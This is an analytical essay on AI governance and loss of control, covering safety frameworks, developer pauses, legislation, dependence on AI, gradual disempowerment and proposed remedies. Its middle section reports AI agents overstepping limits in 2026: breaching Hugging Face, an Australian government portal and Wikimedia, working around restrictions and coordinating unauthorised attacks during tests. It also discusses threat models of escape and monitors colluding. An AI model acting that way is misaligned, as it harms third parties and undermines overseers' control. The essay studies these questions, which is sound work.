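Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable, for instance by requiring better security before it trains a stronger model. A company can revise such rules much faster than a parliament can change a law, which is useful when the technology changes every few months, but it can also drop them just as fast.

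Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for such a change is that if a careful developer stops and its rivals don't, a less careful company will build the dangerous model a few months later anyway. But every developer can make this argument about its rivals, and no one will pause if they all act on it.

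The pressure from abroad may be weaker than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. If US companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting computing power or the use of AI in research would shrink the US lead, though probably not eliminate it. However, a company that pauses alone could still lose customers to an American rival.

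Competition can also favour stricter rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the responsible practices that drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race.

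Developers could relieve the pressure by agreeing to slow down together, but the authorities might treat such an agreement between competitors as illegal collusion. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI has asked US lawmakers whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A government could avoid this problem by requiring the slowdown.

### Law and the pace of legislation

A law binds companies that would rather not comply, and they can't drop it when a rival catches up. But laws take a long time to make. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own had doubled every seven months on average since 2019, and recent models have exceeded that rate. Even at the average rate, if a bill took two years to pass, agents could by then do tasks about eleven times as long as when it was drafted. Any particular tests or model sizes named in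 the bill might no longer be the right ones.

Legislators can reduce this problem by letting a regulator set the thresholds, as Amodei prefers. He proposed five principles for US federal law in an essay on 30 November 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it as a sequel to Amodei's September essay. According to UA.News, companies would have to assess risks before each new training run as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Independent evaluators would work inside each company. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and how fast the strongest models could advance. Amodei suggests starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve its successors.

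A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. A company would have to prove its safeguards were reliable before moving up a level. UA.News notes that they didn't say what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. So far, then, the proposal is more like another developer's rule than a law. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagrees with both companies' view that the industry should slow down.

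Courts can act before legislators do, because they apply laws that already exist. Infostart's *Próbaperek* (2026) describes two lawsuits against OpenAI over what its agents did. In one, the US nonprofit LASST wants to stop the company from developing or running agents that can get into other people's computers without permission. In the other, Florida's attorney general wants a temporary ban on developing new models without safeguards that an outside party has approved. But the plaintiffs have to prove their claims, and lawsuits usually follow harm instead of preventing it.

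### Dependence and the decision to withdraw

If the other layers fail, people can still stop using the system. Suppose they follow a simple rule and withdraw it only if the expected harm exceeds the cost of doing without it:

*pD* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, *D* is the damage it would do, and *C* is the cost of going without the system for that year.

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI system to schedule staff and order drugs. A serious fault would do £500 million of damage. In the first year the old schedulers still work there, so going back to them would cost only £1 million. Then the hospitals dismiss the schedulers, scrap the old software and reorganise the wards around the new system.

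| Year | Cost of a year without the system | Highest yearly chance of disaster the hospitals accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 million | 0.2% |
| 3 | £5 million | 1% |
| 5 | £20 million | 4% |
| 10 | £100 million | 20% |

If the real chance of disaster stays at 2 percent a year, the expected harm is £10 million a year. The hospitals would withdraw the system in year 1 or year 3 but keep it in year 5, although it would be just as dangerous. By year 10, they would keep it even if the chance of disaster were one in six each year.

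Some of this tolerance is sensible. If the system saves many lives, accepting more risk is worthwhile, as it is when people let ambulances drive fast. But *C* also includes the cost of rebuilding what the hospitals got rid of, which doesn't benefit anyone. The hospitals could limit that cost by paying a small team to stay ready to take over, though the team would look like a waste of money every year that nothing went wrong. If the team kept *C* at £5 million, the hospitals would still withdraw the system over a 2 percent risk. People's attachment to a system can also raise *C*, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

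The people who decide may also not be the ones who get hurt. If the hospitals pay for only a quarter of the damage and patients bear the rest, the hospitals will accept a 16 percent chance of disaster in year 5 instead of 4 percent. Making the hospitals liable for all of it would correct this, so better law can make withdrawal more likely, but it would not reduce the losses that withdrawal causes. A country that relied on AI systems for its food, power and payments might find that switching them off would do more harm than almost anything the systems were likely to do. Its government would then have formal control of the systems but little practical ability to switch them off.

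### What AI agents did in 2026

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged in 2026 that their models had got into real computer systems without authorisation during research or testing. The most serious case OpenAI has identified involving its own models was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, about 700 OpenAI agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, and the resulting attack lasted from 8 to 13 July. Agents ran code on the platform's live systems because they were trying to succeed at the test, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

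Some of those affected had nothing to do with AI development. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine breached an Australian government portal, and the company took three months to disclose it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The agent reached non-public files, but The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, says OpenAI's agents made unauthorised edits that readers never saw. The agents also sent the foundation's sites millions of automated requests, which may have caused an outage in May, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026).

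Other agents put 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded on outside websites, where anyone with the link could open them. Because of its anonymisation, OpenAI could not match the images to accounts and tell the users, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. By early October, the company had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that it was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for more cases. OpenAI had said the review could take months.

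During a test, one of Meta's models got into another company's systems and changed them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations. Meta, Anthropic and Google traced their incidents to mistakes people made in setting up the tests, whereas OpenAI's agents worked around the restrictions on them. The OpenAI cases are therefore better evidence that agents will work against containment. The other incidents reveal more about human error, though they also confirm that these models can break into a real organisation once they can reach it.

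The attack on Hugging Face fits Barak's view that current models go wrong while pursuing their task, not some unrelated aim. It fits less well with his hope that AI systems can monitor one another without conspiring, because the agents cooperated on something none of them was authorized to do. But they were all taking the same test, and a monitor with a different task might still have reported them.

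The damage the companies have disclosed is fairly modest for so many incidents. How long some of them took to come to light may be more worrying. If the agent in Australia had altered medical records in June, doctors could have relied on them until September.

### What the pauses achieved

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, and it resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI took these steps while rivals were close behind, so competition doesn't always override safety rules.

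But the interruptions were short. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, yet by late November it had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. These may well have been safer than the model it shelved.

The wider campaign for restraint used the slogan "pacing the frontier," meaning a deliberate limit on how fast the strongest models improve. Siegler (2026) discussed the idea in August in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, but noted that there were no formal agreements to pause or slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Such public support could make it easier to reach agreements or pass laws later, but it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

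Anthropic later delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, according to Amodei's November essay. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says that no incident prompted the delay, and that six weeks is a lot when US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring.

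Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in its share sale prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But smaller research projects continued, and the company released new versions of two models on 9 November. In February, Anthropic had given up its pledge to pause, yet it held back anyway. This suggests that a developer can hold back without a binding rule, but it also means that the developer alone decides when to stop holding back.

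All these measures held back models that were still in training or not yet available to the public. No hospital yet depended on GPT-6.1 Astra, so withholding it mainly hurt OpenAI. The pauses are fairly good evidence that developers will sometimes put safety ahead of a competitive advantage, but they provide very little evidence about whether a society could withdraw a system it relied on.

### From a failed test to a loss of control

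Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more AI systems, and regaining control would require ruinous sacrifices or be impossible. During the attack on Hugging Face, arguably nobody controlled the agents for a few days. The attack still didn't meet the full definition, because OpenAI could stop the agents without giving up anything that it or its customers needed.

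*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" as critical when planning a response. A government that can regain control by accepting terrible losses still has a choice, and might accept them if the alternative were extinction. For any lesser harm, the difference may not matter much, since people who follow the withdrawal rule will refuse to accept such losses.

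Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and Bengio and colleagues don't settle on a probability. Some think it implausible because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Others think even human extinction is plausible. For loss of control to happen, AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position that gave them the opportunity.

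In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. Researchers had seen the relevant abilities only in rudimentary form and only in laboratories, where the systems usually failed in basic ways or got caught. That description now seems too reassuring, because agents have since kept up a coordinated attack on another company for days. But the judgement may still be right, because a system would have to keep running while people tried to shut it down to escape control for good, and the summer's incidents don't show that any system could.

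The February assessment also covers only systems that actively undermine control. It leaves out what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily to stay in charge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes passively ceding control in its definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that, with enough disruption, people can lose control without AI gaining it. If automated systems brought down a country's payments network, for instance, nobody might be in control of it for a while.

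A society could therefore lose the ability to contain AI even if every agent passed its tests, stayed where its developer put it and followed every rule. People still couldn't withdraw the agents if food deliveries would stop without them. A society with a hundred escapes a year could remain in control, provided it noticed them quickly and could manage without the systems involved. Counting incidents is a poor way to tell which society is in control. It would be more useful to know how long people take to notice a problem, whether anyone besides the developer can force a system to stop, and how much harm a week without it would do.

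A government could switch off a widely used AI system for a day, much as hospitals test their emergency generators, to get some idea of how disruptive losing it would be. If officials decided that even a one-day test was too dangerous, they would have learned how dependent the country already was.

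## Whether the shift could be reversed, and by what means

A country that couldn't manage without its AI systems for a single day would find it hard to take power back from them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss might be permanent, because people would lose their bargaining power and skills along with control. People could reverse the shift without giving up AI if they regained effective control.

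Whether people could take power back from AI systems depends a lot on when they tried. Voters who disliked an automated benefits office soon after it opened could elect a government that rehired the caseworkers. The same election would achieve much less in a country where nobody under 60 had ever decided a benefits claim. The loss would be irreversible only if people failed to notice it, or to stop it, while they still could.

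### Conflict and backlash

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that people would probably notice the loss of power and fight it. Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual loss include only reinforcing feedback, in which a change speeds itself up, as when AI firms use their profits to lobby for rules that make them more profitable. He finds no opposing feedback in Kasirzadeh's or Kulveit and colleagues' scenarios, such as layoffs that lead voters to elect a government hostile to AI. He also mentions a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself without limit. They admit that they assume no outside disruption except scarce resources.

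Jedlička's argument depends on people acting on what they believe. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. A prediction can also defeat itself. People who expect AI to take their jobs might restrict it before it can take many jobs, even if the layoffs they had seen were due to bad management. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such responses become strong enough to redirect the development of AI. It could come before anyone has built the AI that people fear.

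His historical cases include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Industrialisation later gave rise to workers' movements that shaped the politics of the twentieth century. The printing press helped spread the ideas of the Reformation, and so may have contributed to the religious wars that followed.

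These cases are good evidence that people rarely accept such upheavals quietly, but weaker evidence that people can undo them. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, soldiers put down the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. The printing press stayed in use too, and the conflicts it contributed to were between groups of people. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

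The labour movement is his best case because it won lasting concessions, but it won them partly by going on strike. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes how real wages in Britain stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose rapidly. Hand-weavers had little bargaining power once power looms could do their work. Later factory workers had more, since the factories couldn't run without them. This history fits Kulveit and colleagues' view that people have power over institutions that need them. It suggests that a backlash is much more likely to succeed if it comes before AI has replaced most workers.

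Kulveit and colleagues expect automated police and surveillance to contain a revolt. Jedlička thinks they treat revolt too briefly, but he concedes that a government that suppresses an uprising may end up stronger for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, since we know that past societies recovered from technological shocks partly because we are descended from the ones that did. Unrest could also hasten people's loss of power if a frightened government responded by buying police robots.

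His point about differences between countries may be more important. He expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would make a global, permanent loss of power less likely. A country that still ran its own hospitals and courts could show others that this was possible and train their staff. But it might fall behind richer or better-armed rivals that had automated everything. How long it could hold out would depend on how far behind it fell.

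### Signs of resistance

Jedlička lists forms of resistance ranging from hunger strikes against the development of the most advanced AI to attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data. Unions have also bargained and gone on strike over AI, including Hollywood's screenwriters in 2023. Jedlička does not say how many people take part, and acknowledges that the protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. He thinks they could grow, because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better at organising than weavers were.

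The clearest signs of resistance from 2026 are the two lawsuits against OpenAI and the state laws against AI personhood. Oklahoma's House approved its ban by 94 votes to 2, but the margin was so wide partly because no AI system there owned property, so nobody would have lost anything under the ban. A vote on whether to raise taxes to keep human staff would be a better test of resistance.

Most people who use AI don't seem to be resisting it. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians, Lee Vinsel said people were taking up generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable. Someone can still use a chatbot at work and vote for a candidate who wants to restrict AI. But daily use also gives some people a reason to defend it. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the industry, and the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o might join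 them for other reasons.

### Whether slow change leaves people in control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic than Jedlička, and their optimism doesn't depend on revolt. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. Invention can be fast while the later steps take decades. A hospital may have to test a new system, retrain its staff, change its procedures and satisfy regulators before the system makes much difference.

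Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge throughout, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work. They think this requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They also consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. But they present all this as the median outcome, and say they don't know what would come after the world they describe.

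If AI's effects arrive over decades, people would have time to notice and correct mistakes. That would help a great deal, but a slow loss of power, such as the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, can still be permanent. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people turned to mental work, and it is unclear what they would turn to next. The post argues that if AI could do most mental work within a few decades, "normal" would be the wrong word for it.

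The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the people whose job is to control AI would really control it. The furniture company's owner has that job, but she can't check or judge most of what her system buys. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could nominally come true, with millions of people working as supervisors, even if most of them had as little control as she does.

Neither author seems to have retracted the main claim, but they have clarified its scope. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) explains that slow adoption is a reason to expect slow effects on jobs. It doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Nor does it protect against AI agents that break out of a test, since Hugging Face didn't have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to attack it.

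Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have extended their argument that AI is a normal technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stresses that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, now includes one on why AI won't replace software engineers and another on why AI agents can't yet do open-ended research. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades and said that people have "a lot of collective agency" in shaping it.

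In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The forum version of the essay adds that the paper's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have proved false or soon will. Experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters support this criticism, at least for short text conversations.

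### Whether loyal AI would solve the problem

Future AI systems might help people keep control. *Gradual disempowerment*, from 80,000 Hours, lists this among the reasons someone might not worry, since AI systems that don't scheme against people could help people deal with everything else. An AI adviser loyal to the furniture company's owner could warn her that the old purchasing staff were leaving and nobody else understood the suppliers. One loyal to a voter could explain what a 900-page bill would do to his pension.

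This is a good reason to think that people would notice the problem, but it is less clear that they could act on it. In the scenario that 80,000 Hours describes, a company's board tries to go against its AI system's advice, and the share price collapses because the AI had a much better strategy. Even though the AI is honest, the board has to choose between keeping control and the company's survival. Warnings would also come at a bad time, since the first organisations to hand over decisions would mostly see their profits or votes increase.

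Suppose ten companies are each deciding whether to let AI run them. Handing over control earns a company an extra £3 million a year, but it also makes the market harder for people to understand, which costs all ten companies £1 million each. A company that hands over control therefore gains a net £2 million, whatever the others do. If all ten do it, each ends up £7 million worse off. An adviser loyal to one company would have to tell it to go ahead, while warning that the overall result would be bad.

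The companies could escape by agreeing to a penalty of more than £2 million for anyone who hands over control. AI could make such agreements much easier by drafting the contract, proposing a fair penalty and checking whether anyone was cheating, and it could do the same for treaties between countries. Loyal AI might therefore weaken competitive pressure, but only if people used it to bargain as well as to compete, and if somebody could enforce the result. Competition law might forbid the agreement, just as developers worry it would forbid a joint slowdown.

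An AI adviser loyal to humanity as a whole might refuse to recommend the handover. But few companies would buy one if a rival product did whatever was best for the company, so this solution would also need a rule that applied to everyone.

### What each remedy acts on

Some remedies deal with inequality between people and others with control by AI. A few could help with both:

| Remedy | How it would work | What it acts on | Main weakness |
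|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | The state pays every household | Inequality | Households come to depend on the state |
| Taxes on AI use | Governments collect revenue that taxes on wages no longer bring in | Inequality | Firms can avoid the tax by running AI on their own machines |
| Broad ownership of AI capital | Households receive dividends and votes | Inequality, and control if the owners can direct the managers | Small owners have little reason to check what managers do |
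| Minimum human participation | The law reserves some decisions for people | Control by AI | People may approve what they can't judge |
| Limits on AI personhood | AI systems can't own property or sue | Control by AI | AI can still manage what people own |
| AI delegates for citizens | AI systems speak and negotiate for individuals | Both | Citizens can't easily tell whether a delegate is loyal |
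| Measures of human influence | Officials track who really decides | Both, indirectly | Measuring a loss doesn't stop it |
| International limits on pace | Countries agree to slow AI down together | Control by AI | Countries and companies can cheat |

### Paying people when wages shrink

A basic income has to come from somewhere, and taxes on work would bring in less and less. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of the economy:

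(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how sensitive taxable income from work is to tax. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5 percent of the economy when capital receives 40 percent of income, about 9 percent when it receives 90 percent, and 1 percent when it receives 99 percent.

Irwin and colleagues suggest researching a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. AI companies already charge by the token, so the tax would be a percentage of the bill. The country where the customer lives would receive the money, so Argentina could tax its residents' use of a model that an American company runs in Ireland.

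To collect the tax, the government would have to trust somebody's count. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company whose computers run the model should check the count from outside. If that fails, the government would charge a standard rate for that type of model, much as Norway taxes oil at standard prices. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues rate the tax as highly auditable but admit that researchers haven't worked out how to do the outside check or set the standard rates. For now, every audit would therefore require access to the model itself, which companies are most reluctant to give.

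An alternative is to tax the computing operations a model performs, which may be easier to count than tokens. But if a developer halved the number of operations a model needed, the government would receive half as much tax for the same work. A token tax would still raise the same amount, because the number of tokens would not have changed.

Both taxes could drive companies abroad, and powerful countries might not tolerate them. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries, such as the European Union, would be harder to threaten than a single country. They also suggest exempting smaller companies, and perhaps collecting the tax only once AI profits are very large.

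A more serious problem is that Irwin and colleagues want to tax only final consumption, so that the tax doesn't discourage investment. They say that a chatbot one business sells to another would be exempt, so a company could replace its accountants with AI and pay no token tax on the work. That undermines one of the main reasons for taxing robots, which is to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. Two automated firms that sold each other steel and mining robots would pay no token tax either. The proposal also covers only a period in which people are still the main consumers, and does not address an economy in which AI consumes as well as produces.

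The token tax is therefore a remedy for inequality, but it could even weaken people's control over the state. A government that relied on the tax would be living on AI revenue, and Irwin and colleagues compare such a government to an oil state that neglects its citizens. The tax could fund an income for everyone, but it would give the government no new reason to pay one. They propose passing the law early, before governments lose the incentive to look after people.

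Broad ownership would give people income that didn't depend on a minister's goodwill. Irwin and colleagues mention sovereign wealth funds, which invest for a whole country, and running AI as a public utility. But spreading ownership can weaken supervision. Suppose 50 million citizens own equal shares in a fund, and its AI managers waste £5 billion a year. Each citizen loses £100 a year, which may not justify spending a week reading the accounts. A single owner would lose the whole £5 billion and probably hire auditors.

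Citizens could elect trustees and give them a large staff of their own to check the managers. That would restore some control, but it would also give the trustees a lot of power over everyone else's money. A fund like this would deal with both problems only if voters could remove the trustees and the trustees could overrule the AI in practice.

### Keeping people in the decisions

A law could reserve certain decisions for people, such as whether to evict a tenant or start a war. The simplest version would require only a person's signature. But if an official signs 400 evictions a day that an AI system prepared, the system is probably making the decisions, even though the official is obeying the law.

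A better rule might require people to stay able to do the work. For instance, hospitals could be required to schedule their own staff and order their own drugs without AI for two weeks every year. This would be more expensive than requiring a signature, and patients might wait longer during those weeks. But it would make the AI system easier to withdraw, and workers would keep some bargaining power because their employers would still need them. Like other expensive rules, it would be harder to enforce the more a company could save by ignoring it, especially if the company had competitors in countries without the rule.

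Limits on AI personhood would require less sacrifice, because they take nothing away from anyone at present. They would stop AI systems from accumulating wealth in their own names, and passing them now would be much easier than taking property away from AI later. However, they would not affect an AI manager that runs everything for an inattentive owner. They also rule out the bargain that Salib and Goldstein propose, in which AI systems behave because they have property to lose. People who think developers can keep AI obedient will consider this a minor loss, but those who expect AI systems to have aims of their own may not.

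### Delegates and measurements

People could send their own AI systems to take part in decisions instead of keeping AI out of them. 80,000 Hours reports that Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests while staying competitive with other AI systems. A resident's delegate might read every planning notice, ask her what she thinks about the ones that affect her street, and argue for her view at the hearing. A council would learn more from this than from 500 comments an AI system had written without asking anyone.

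Delegates could easily make inequality worse if some people had better ones than others. Irwin and colleagues cite research on unequal access to AI agents. People can differ in whether they have agents, how good those agents are and how many they have. A property developer with a thousand excellent delegates would overwhelm a tenant with one bad one. The state could give everyone the same delegate, but a government that controlled the delegates could influence what every citizen asked for.

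A delegate's loyalty is also hard to check. The resident could read a few of her delegate's arguments each month, or have another company's delegate review them. If she stopped reading them, and gradually stopped having opinions about planning, her delegate would be in much the same position as an adviser whose every recommendation she signed. Delegates therefore extend people's control only as long as people keep deciding what they want.

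Measures of human influence could show when that stops happening. RAND's counts of who can settle a vote are one example, and 80,000 Hours also lists tracking the influence of people and AI in the economy, culture and politics. A government could publish a decline every year and do nothing about it, so a measure is most useful if people decide in advance what it will trigger. For example, a law might require a benefits office to go back to human decisions for six months if its officials caught fewer than 80 percent of the errors that inspectors had planted. However, the office would then have a reason to train its staff to spot planted errors instead of real ones.

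### Slowing everyone down

An international limit on the pace of AI development is the most direct response to competition. No country would fall behind by slowing down if all of them had to, and companies could keep human checks without losing ground to foreign rivals that skip them. But the limit wouldn't redistribute anything, and it could prolong the lead of whoever already had the strongest models.

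Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such limits could last. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, international inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Those efforts only partly worked, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because its basic methods are well known and rival states can match the leading systems within months. They are also wary of rules that restrict companies before anyone has shown harm, and of rules that a president imposes without the legislature.

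Advanced chips are a partial exception. A few rich countries have most of them, and Irwin and colleagues discuss a proposal for an international register of who owns them. A register could reveal a very large training project. It would be less useful against a model that already exists, since anyone with the file can copy it, or against better algorithms that need fewer chips. An agreement might therefore slow development of the strongest new systems for a few years without controlling how people use older ones. The delay would still be valuable if governments used it to put other protections in place.

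Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society resilient, with defences in many places, than rely on a single barrier. They are writing about misuse, but the same approach could limit dependence on AI. For example, hospitals could maintain the ability to run without their AI systems, which wouldn't require an agreement between China and the United States. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that neglect resilience may eventually have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

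### If people act too late

Nearly all these remedies need someone who can enforce them. A token tax needs a tax office that AI firms can't ignore, and a ban on AI property needs courts that people still control. Passing laws early helps, but a later government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal them. A skill that thousands of nurses practise would be harder to take away because it doesn't depend on a law.

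People who had lost control completely would have few ways to regain it on their own. They might persuade rulers who still had some control to share it, or find AI systems that would help them. They might also get help from abroad. If one country had kept enough engineers who could run a power grid by hand, it could send them to a neighbour that wanted to switch off its AI systems. That is a reason for countries not to adopt AI in the same way at the same time, even if those that hold back are poorer for it.

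## Whether a world run by AI would be a catastrophe

People who had permanently lost power to AI systems would not necessarily be poor or unhappy. The systems might run hospitals, courts and farms so well that nearly everyone lived longer and better than they do now. Some people would call that a catastrophe anyway, and others would be delighted. They disagree partly because "catastrophe" can refer to three different harms. People could suffer or die. They could live well but no longer steer their future. Or the future could contain less of value by any standard, even one that gives humans no special importance.

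Three imaginary cases help to separate these harms:

| Case | Do people suffer or die? | Can they steer their future? | Does the future contain less of value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI institutions keep a rich population comfortable, and it can't change them | Not while the institutions provide for it | No | Perhaps, since nobody can improve on the institutions |
| A population knowingly hands over decisions and can take them back | No | Yes, if it really can take them back | Probably not |
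| AI successors with rich lives of their own replace people | Not if people die out peacefully | No | Not if the successors' lives count as much as ours |

### Lost self-government as the catastrophe

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy it, and so would a bad society that nobody could ever escape. Ord includes societies that most of their members want, because people can settle for much less than they could have had. The comfortable population's situation might therefore be an existential catastrophe even if everyone in it was content.

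Kulveit and colleagues apply Ord's idea to relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Almost all economic activity might eventually go into computing infrastructure and calculations that people neither understand nor care about. Even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level, they would count this as "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it had chosen.

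Kulveit and colleagues are less certain about culture. They say it would not obviously be bad in itself if AI systems made most films, books and lessons, but still made them for people. They worry that people would be less able to resist harmful ideologies and addictive entertainment. That is a reason to value control for what it prevents, and someone could accept it without thinking control is valuable in itself.

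Ord's definition of existential catastrophe doesn't settle whether a world run by AI would be one. If a benevolent AI cured every disease and helped people flourish on other planets, humanity would have fulfilled much of its potential without deciding anything. To call that a catastrophe, we have to add that self-government is a large part of what makes a future good. That claim is somewhat plausible. A woman whose parents chose her job, her husband and her house might have an excellent life and still have a serious complaint. But she would also have friends, children and music, and it is hard to believe that her situation is nearly as bad as being dead. Losing self-government seems very bad in itself, though not as bad as extinction.

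Control also lets people correct their values. If a benevolent AI had taken over in 1700 and enforced the morality of the time forever, slavery might still be legal. An AI that revised its own morality could avoid this, but people would then have to live with revisions they couldn't overrule. The computer scientist Ernest Davis has said he would feel safer with a superintelligence that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out morality for itself. Both kinds of AI seem unsafe unless people can change their values later.

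### Whether results matter more than who decides

Human control has an awful record. Societies run by people have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, as Kulveit and colleagues themselves mention. If AI institutions would do better, someone who cares mainly about how people's lives go has a good reason to prefer them.

In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark imagines a superintelligence that governs the world. It divides the Earth into sectors with different laws, so that religious people can live in a pious sector and pleasure-seekers in another. It eliminates disease, poverty and crime, and forbids making weapons or building a rival superintelligence. Many people are still dissatisfied. Some resent the surveillance or want more children than the AI allows, and nobody has a say in humanity's collective future. These are real complaints, but they might matter little to a father whose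 daughter would otherwise have died of malaria.

Tegmark also describes an AI that hides its existence and makes sure things go well, while people believe they are in charge. If only people's experiences matter, these people have lost nothing. Yet many of us would want to know if we were living in such a world, which suggests that we value having control as well as feeling that we have it.

A more practical objection is that welfare without power may not last. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. A farmer looks after cattle only while they are profitable, and institutions that no longer needed people might likewise stop looking after them. People might still get virtual entertainment and mood-improving drugs almost free, even if they could no longer afford land and energy.

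Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that the institutions that keep the population comfortable stop doing so. If nobody can correct such a failure, the chance that the institutions are still providing for people is about 37 percent after 100 years and 5 percent after 300. If people could correct nine failures in ten, the chances would be about 90 and 74 percent. Someone who cares only about welfare therefore has a reason to want people to keep some control. But human control also brings dangers, such as nuclear war, and if those were greater than the danger it removes, the same person would have a reason to prefer the AI institutions.

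### Klein's button

In *Would You Press This Button?* (New York Times, 18 October 2026), the columnist Ezra Klein imagines offering Americans a red button that would make China far more advanced than any other country. Americans would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and machines to do their work. But they would barely understand what was happening at the forefront of science or politics, and they could never get their power back. Klein thinks many people who build AI hope for a more extreme version of this, with AI in China's place.

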